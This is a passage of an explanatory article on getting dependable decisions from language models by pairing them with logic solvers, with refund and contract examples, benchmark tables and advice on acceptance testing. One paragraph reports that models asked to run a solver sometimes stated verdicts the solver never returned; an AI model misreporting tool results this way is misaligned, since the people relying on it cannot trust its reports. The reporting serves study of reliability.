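Schatsky then interviewed executives about 22 uses of generative AI that they considered successful. In 91% of these, AI took over tasks that workers used to do, and in 64%, speed was part of the benefit. Schatsky argues that companies gain more from using the technology for new products and growth than from using it only to cut costs. One of the studies behind this argument covers about 2,000 companies from 2010 to 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The interviews came from Schatsky's own professional network and didn't cover costs or revenue, so they aren't enough to determine how much the choice of model matters, though two companies can get different results from the same model.

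This weakens only the broadest version of the claim. A company's strategy affects how much it earns from both good text and good inference, so the effect of strategy doesn't show which is worth more.

Work for paying clients is a stricter test than surveys of managers. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best result rose from 2.5% when the index began to 16.1%, by Claude Fable 5, in July 2026. Many of these projects require visual skill, so weaknesses in writing and reasoning don't fully explain the remaining gap.

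### Where the claim holds

Reasoning matters more than text generation for decisions that must follow from rules or records and that take a long time to check, such as refund decisions, tax returns, monthly accounts and contract reviews. A clumsily worded refusal of a refund does a company little harm if the decision is correct, but a wrong refusal may lose it a customer or lead to a lawsuit, however well it is written. Good prose can even do harm by hiding an error, as it did for the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong advice.

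Reasoning does not matter more than text generation for most drafting, editing and brainstorming, where the user knows what the text should say and reads it anyway. The same is true of translations and summaries if the reader can compare them with the source. These uses make up a large part of what people use ChatGPT for at work, so it would be wrong to say that most practical use depends on reasoning.

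Long jobs for agents are harder to classify. Polished writing does little for an agent that has to change 60 files or run a television schedule, but the failures in Agents' Last Exam and SWE-CoWork came at least as much from missing knowledge, unanswered questions and unfinished work as from invalid reasoning steps. Perfect logic alone would still leave many of these jobs unfinished. Reasoning matters more than text generation here only if "reasoning" includes keeping track of a task until it is done.

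## How can a business get dependable inferences from a model that sometimes errs?

When a decision must follow from rules, a company can have a language model translate the policy and the customer's request into formal rules and facts, then have a solver draw the conclusion. A solver is an ordinary program that derives the consequences of formal rules exactly, so errors don't build up with each step of the deduction. Even the deepest PROLONG problems, on which Al-Negheimish and colleagues found GPT-5.5 unreliable, are easy for a solver. Most of the remaining risk is that the model gets the translation wrong.

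### A refund request from text to answer

Suppose a shop has this policy:

> We refund unopened items that customers return within 30 days of delivery, except clearance items. We refund faulty items, including clearance items, that customers return within 365 days of delivery. We give no other refunds.

A customer writes that a kettle from the clearance sale arrived 40 days ago, worked at first and no longer heats. The model translates the policy and the request into formal statements, which read like this in plain notation:

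- If unopened and days ≤ 30 and not clearance, then refund.
- If faulty and days ≤ 365, then refund.
- If refund, then either (unopened and days ≤ 30 and not clearance) or (faulty and days ≤ 365).
- Clearance. Days = 40. Not unopened. Faulty.

To find out whether a refund follows, the solver adds the statement "no refund" and searches for a way to make all the statements true at once. It finds none, because the kettle is faulty and 40 is less than 365, so the second statement requires a refund. The solver then replaces "no refund" with "refund" and finds no conflict. The two checks together have four possible results.

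| Adding "refund" | Adding "no refund" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Conflict | The shop must give a refund |
| Conflict | No conflict | The shop must refuse |
| No conflict | No conflict | A fact is missing, so the software should ask for it |
| Conflict | Conflict | The rules or facts contradict each other, so an employee should look |

Finally, the software writes the answer: "Yes, you can return the kettle. We don't normally refund clearance items, but yours is faulty and arrived less than a year ago." A language model can write this reply, but a fixed template for each result is safer because it can't change the verdict.

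The solver needs the third rule to conclude that the shop should refuse, because without it nothing would rule out a refund on some other ground. Any employee would assume this rule, but real policies leave many such assumptions unstated, so the translation has to include them.

### An error the solver cannot catch

If the model applies the exception to both kinds of refund, the second statement becomes "if faulty and days ≤ 365 and not clearance, then refund", and the third changes in the same way. The solver then concludes that the shop must refuse to refund the kettle. Every step is valid, but the conclusion is wrong because one premise doesn't match the policy.

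A solver catches only translations it can't read, such as one with a missing bracket. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists many errors that leave a readable formula, including a reversed "if" and "then", a dropped "not", and "some" in place of "all". Missing conditions are just as hard to notice. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a rule that granted parental leave to every full-time employee but left out the required year of service. A test case about an employee with eight months of service exposed the mistake.

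Still, a wrong rule is easier to fix than an error in a chain of thought. The company translates its policy into rules once, so an expert can read and correct them, and the company can reuse them for every request. But the model has to translate each request separately, and it can misread one customer's message without affecting the others.

### Nine large models and three small ones with a solver

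McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, compared the two ways of working on PrOntoQA, the set of generated true-or-false questions about categories. They tested three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 questions they wrote, which needed one, two or three steps and were made hard with false categories and irrelevant statements. In one example, the model must decide whether Alex is luminous, given that each sheep is a feline, every feline is a snake, each snake is luminous and Alex is a sheep, along with a dozen other statements.

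Each model was tested with up to six prompts. The table shows its accuracy and the average number of tokens it wrote when it received only the question, and its accuracy when the prompt explained how to work forward from the facts.

| Model | Question only | Tokens written | Told to work forward from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2023) | 47% | 20 | 69% |
| Gemini, first release (2023) | 48% | 3 | 72% |
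| GPT-4 (2023) | 83% | 2 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 73.3% | 88 | 98.3% |
| Claude (2024) | 83% | 316 | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.3% | 300 | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 94.3% | 1,812 | 97% |
| o3 (2025) | 96.7% | 891 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 98.7% | 214 | 100% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. In the last column, o3 completed only 123 answers because of technical problems and usage limits. An appendix gives 89.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the question only, so either that figure or the table's probably has its digits swapped.

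GPT-3 and the first Gemini did no better than guessing when given only the question. GPT-4 scored 98.7% when told to work backward from the question, and no 2024 model beat that score with any prompt. McGinness and Baumgartner therefore attribute most of the progress between 2023 and 2024 to models writing a chain of thought without being asked, and the progress after that to reasoning models. At least 99% of the three 2025 models' correct answers contained every step the proof needed. Even a perfect score with complete steps can't show whether a model is reasoning or, as the paper's title puts it, "imitating" reasoning.

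McGinness and Baumgartner then gave the questions to Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon 3 10B, which are small enough to run on one ordinary graphics card. These models only had to rewrite each question as a list of facts, rules and one query. A program converted the list into the input language of Microsoft's Z3 solver. In most runs, Z3 checked both the query and its opposite, as in the kettle example. If both checks gave the same result, the translation had to be wrong, and the model could try to repair it.

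The small models with the Z3 solver scored between 98.3% and 100%, against 91.7% to 97% for DeepSeek-R1 without a solver. They also needed much less computing. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. That gives 2 × 12 billion × 1,293, or about 31 trillion operations per question, for Gemma and 2 × 37 billion × 1,928, or about 143 trillion, for DeepSeek-R1. This matches McGinness and Baumgartner's estimate that the method needs about 20% as much computing. With three worked examples in the prompt instead of one, it needed 25% to 36% as much as DeepSeek-R1. Z3 took no more than 10 milliseconds to solve a question.

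The best large models also got nearly everything right, so the study is better evidence of lower cost than of higher accuracy. Its text was also very easy to translate, since every sentence had one of a few fixed forms. Even so, when McGinness and Baumgartner replaced the names and categories with new ones, Falcon's score fell from 99.7% to 93.0%, so the method doesn't remove a small model's dependence on wording. Phi-4 and Gemma were hardly affected.

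### When the text is harder to translate

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the method, showed that translation would be the difficult part. It had GPT-4 translate problems for several solvers. On LSAT questions, only 32.6% of the translations ran, and 60.0% of those led to the right answer. The solver's error messages can show that a formula is malformed, but not that it misstates the problem. Sending them back to GPT-4 raised the share that ran to 39.8%, but accuracy among those fell to 58.8%.

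Whether a solver helps also depends on the kind of problem. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025), GPT-4o solved 8.9% of hard logic grid puzzles with a chain of thought and 62.1% when it described the puzzle in code for a solver. These puzzles include every rule, and the hard part is searching the possible arrangements. On EntailmentBank, whose questions rely on unstated common knowledge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 27.4% when it had to use a solver. The gap would probably be smaller in a fairer comparison, because GPT-4o saw a worked example for the puzzles but none for EntailmentBank.

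The problem seen with EntailmentBank also occurs with contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements, contradicted them, or did neither. In the table, an unsupported conclusion is a statement that the model labeled as following from the contract when the contract neither implied nor contradicted it.

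| Model | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, with solver | Unsupported conclusions, model alone | Unsupported conclusions, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

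With every model, the solver reduced the number of unsupported conclusions, the errors a company would most want to avoid. But only Claude became more accurate overall. The other models often left out something the conclusion needed or wrote code that never ran, which happened in 23.6% of DeepSeek's cases. Some models also added assumptions that weren't in the contract.

Wang and colleagues also asked each model to run the solver and report the verdict. All five models sometimes reported a verdict that the solver had not returned. GPT-OSS did so in 15.3% of cases and Qwen in 52.5%. A company should therefore have its own software call the solver and record the output, instead of relying on the model's report.

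Some of the difficulty is in the contracts. Under one clause, the recipient may use information solely for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. People trained in formal reasoning agreed on 81.0% of labels for whether such conclusions follow, so better translation alone can't settle every case, and the company has to decide what its own policy means.

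### Amazon's version and checks on agents

Since August 2025, AWS has sold Automated Reasoning checks, a product based on this method. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Models translate a company's policy into rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, several models each translate the answer into logic, and by default the product gives a verdict only if three translations agree.

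Their main example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the price with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to what visitors spend. The question is whether a senior with $35.40 can visit in the low season. Without credits, the senior can't, because $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the fee makes it $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75. With credits, the smaller discount and the fee make the price $38.125, but $15 of that can be paid with credits costing $9, so the total with tax is about $35.34. The solver found this option, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both accepted the answer that the money was not enough.

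AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in detecting correct answers. The closest figure the researchers report is 99.4%, the share of 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. A product that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The table shows what the product and several alternatives approved.

| Method | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Wrong share of approvals |
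|---|---|---|---|
| Product, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Product, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with longer reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The product let through the fewest wrong answers, but it approved only 15% of the correct ones, and about one in 18 of its approvals was still wrong. These results come from Amazon's own researchers, who had no reason to make the product look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues independently tested the method, but not the product. AWS has since added tools for improving the rules, and notes in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. The product also returns findings without blocking answers, so the customer still has to decide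 what to do with answers that fail.

Other systems check what an agent does instead of what it says. *NOMOS* (2026) turns the written policies of τ²-bench into checks that run before an agent changes a record. The violation rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% in the retail tasks, counting only the 16 airline and 11 retail clauses that the checks encode. A reviewing model found 14 further changes that passed the checks but broke other clauses. In one of them, the agent had not recalculated a price.

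Some clauses are hard to check from the action alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 43 separate requirements in the airline policy and finds that 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, a program given only the final booking can't check whether the customer confirmed a change.

### Running code, voting and review

A model can also write and run an ordinary program without a solver. This removes arithmetic slips, because the computer does the calculation, but it can't correct a misunderstood rule. The model that worked out income tax from the rates instead of the official table would have got the same wrong figure by running code. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) reports that, on problems that ask for the best solution, programs in which the model had written its own search often returned a solution that worked but wasn't the best. Programs that used a solver either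 proved that their solution was the best or ran out of time. When solver programs gave wrong results, the main cause was a misreading of the task.

Asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random errors. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five answers is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But if the model misreads the clearance exception every time, the majority answer will be wrong too. An and colleagues' results suggest that such repeated errors are common. A majority of three model judgements approved 35 wrong answers, exactly as many as a single judgement did. Disagreement between the answers can still show which cases to send to an employee.

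A second model can review the first one's work, but it may approve almost everything. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), two models judged whether translations into logic were correct. They accepted over 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the wrong ones. If a fifth of all translations were wrong, 19.6% of those the weaker judge approved would still be wrong, so the review would remove almost none of the errors. Stronger reviewers do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Amazon's test. A company can test its own reviewer by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

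Human reviewers can ask the customer a question or notice that a rule makes no sense, but they get tired and tend to trust fluent text. They use their time better if they check the rules instead of every answer. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a tool drafted 45 rules from the retail, airline and telecom policies, and people corrected them by hand. The result was 583 lines of Lean to review once. AWS makes such a review easier by generating situations that the rules allow and showing an expert the most suspicious first, to accept or reject. With the misplaced exception, one situation might be that a customer gets no refund for a faulty clearance kettle after 40 days, which any shop employee would reject.

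### An acceptance test

Whichever remedy a company chooses, it can test the whole system on its own cases before relying on it. Most of the cases should be real ones with known answers. Others should probe the weaknesses that earlier tests exposed, as in these examples for the shop:

| Kind of case | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Real case | The faulty clearance kettle that arrived 40 days ago | Refund |
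| Reworded copy | The same request with the facts in another order and "broken" for "no longer heats" | Refund |
| One step longer than usual | An unopened, full-price kettle that came two days before a lamp, which arrived 29 days ago | Refuse, since 31 days have passed |
| Missing fact | An opened kettle that arrived 12 days ago, with no reason for the return | Ask whether it is faulty |
| Contradictory facts | An unopened, full-price kettle that arrived 12 days ago according to the customer and 40 days ago according to the order record | Pass to an employee |

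A business testing a model should check the answer key first. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited published tests of policy decisions and found faults in the expected answers, including different answers for identical inputs. Two employees should therefore answer each case independently, without seeing the model's response. If they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and the business should clarify it before counting the model's answer as an error.

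The company should count wrong refunds, wrong refusals and unanswered cases separately, because a system could avoid every mistake by passing all cases to an employee, which would make it useless. A system that never asks questions will get the cases with missing facts wrong.

### What a clean result proves

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets all n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting all 300 cases right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the company sees no failures in 300 cases, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

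| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 test cases raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%. For a shop with 10,000 requests a year, even a 1% limit allows up to 100 wrong decisions, so the size of the test should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

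The calculation assumes independent cases. A system that misunderstands a rule will probably fail on all four wordings of a request that involves it. If 75 requests are tested in four wordings each and there are no failures, it is safer to count 75 cases than 300, which gives a limit of about 4%. The extra wordings are still worth including because they show whether answers depend on phrasing.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. If 2% of requests involve clearance items, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. Six right answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% on clearance items, so rare requests where errors are expensive need their own test. If the company corrects a rule after a failure, or the supplier replaces the model, the company needs a new test with cases that nobody used to make the correction.
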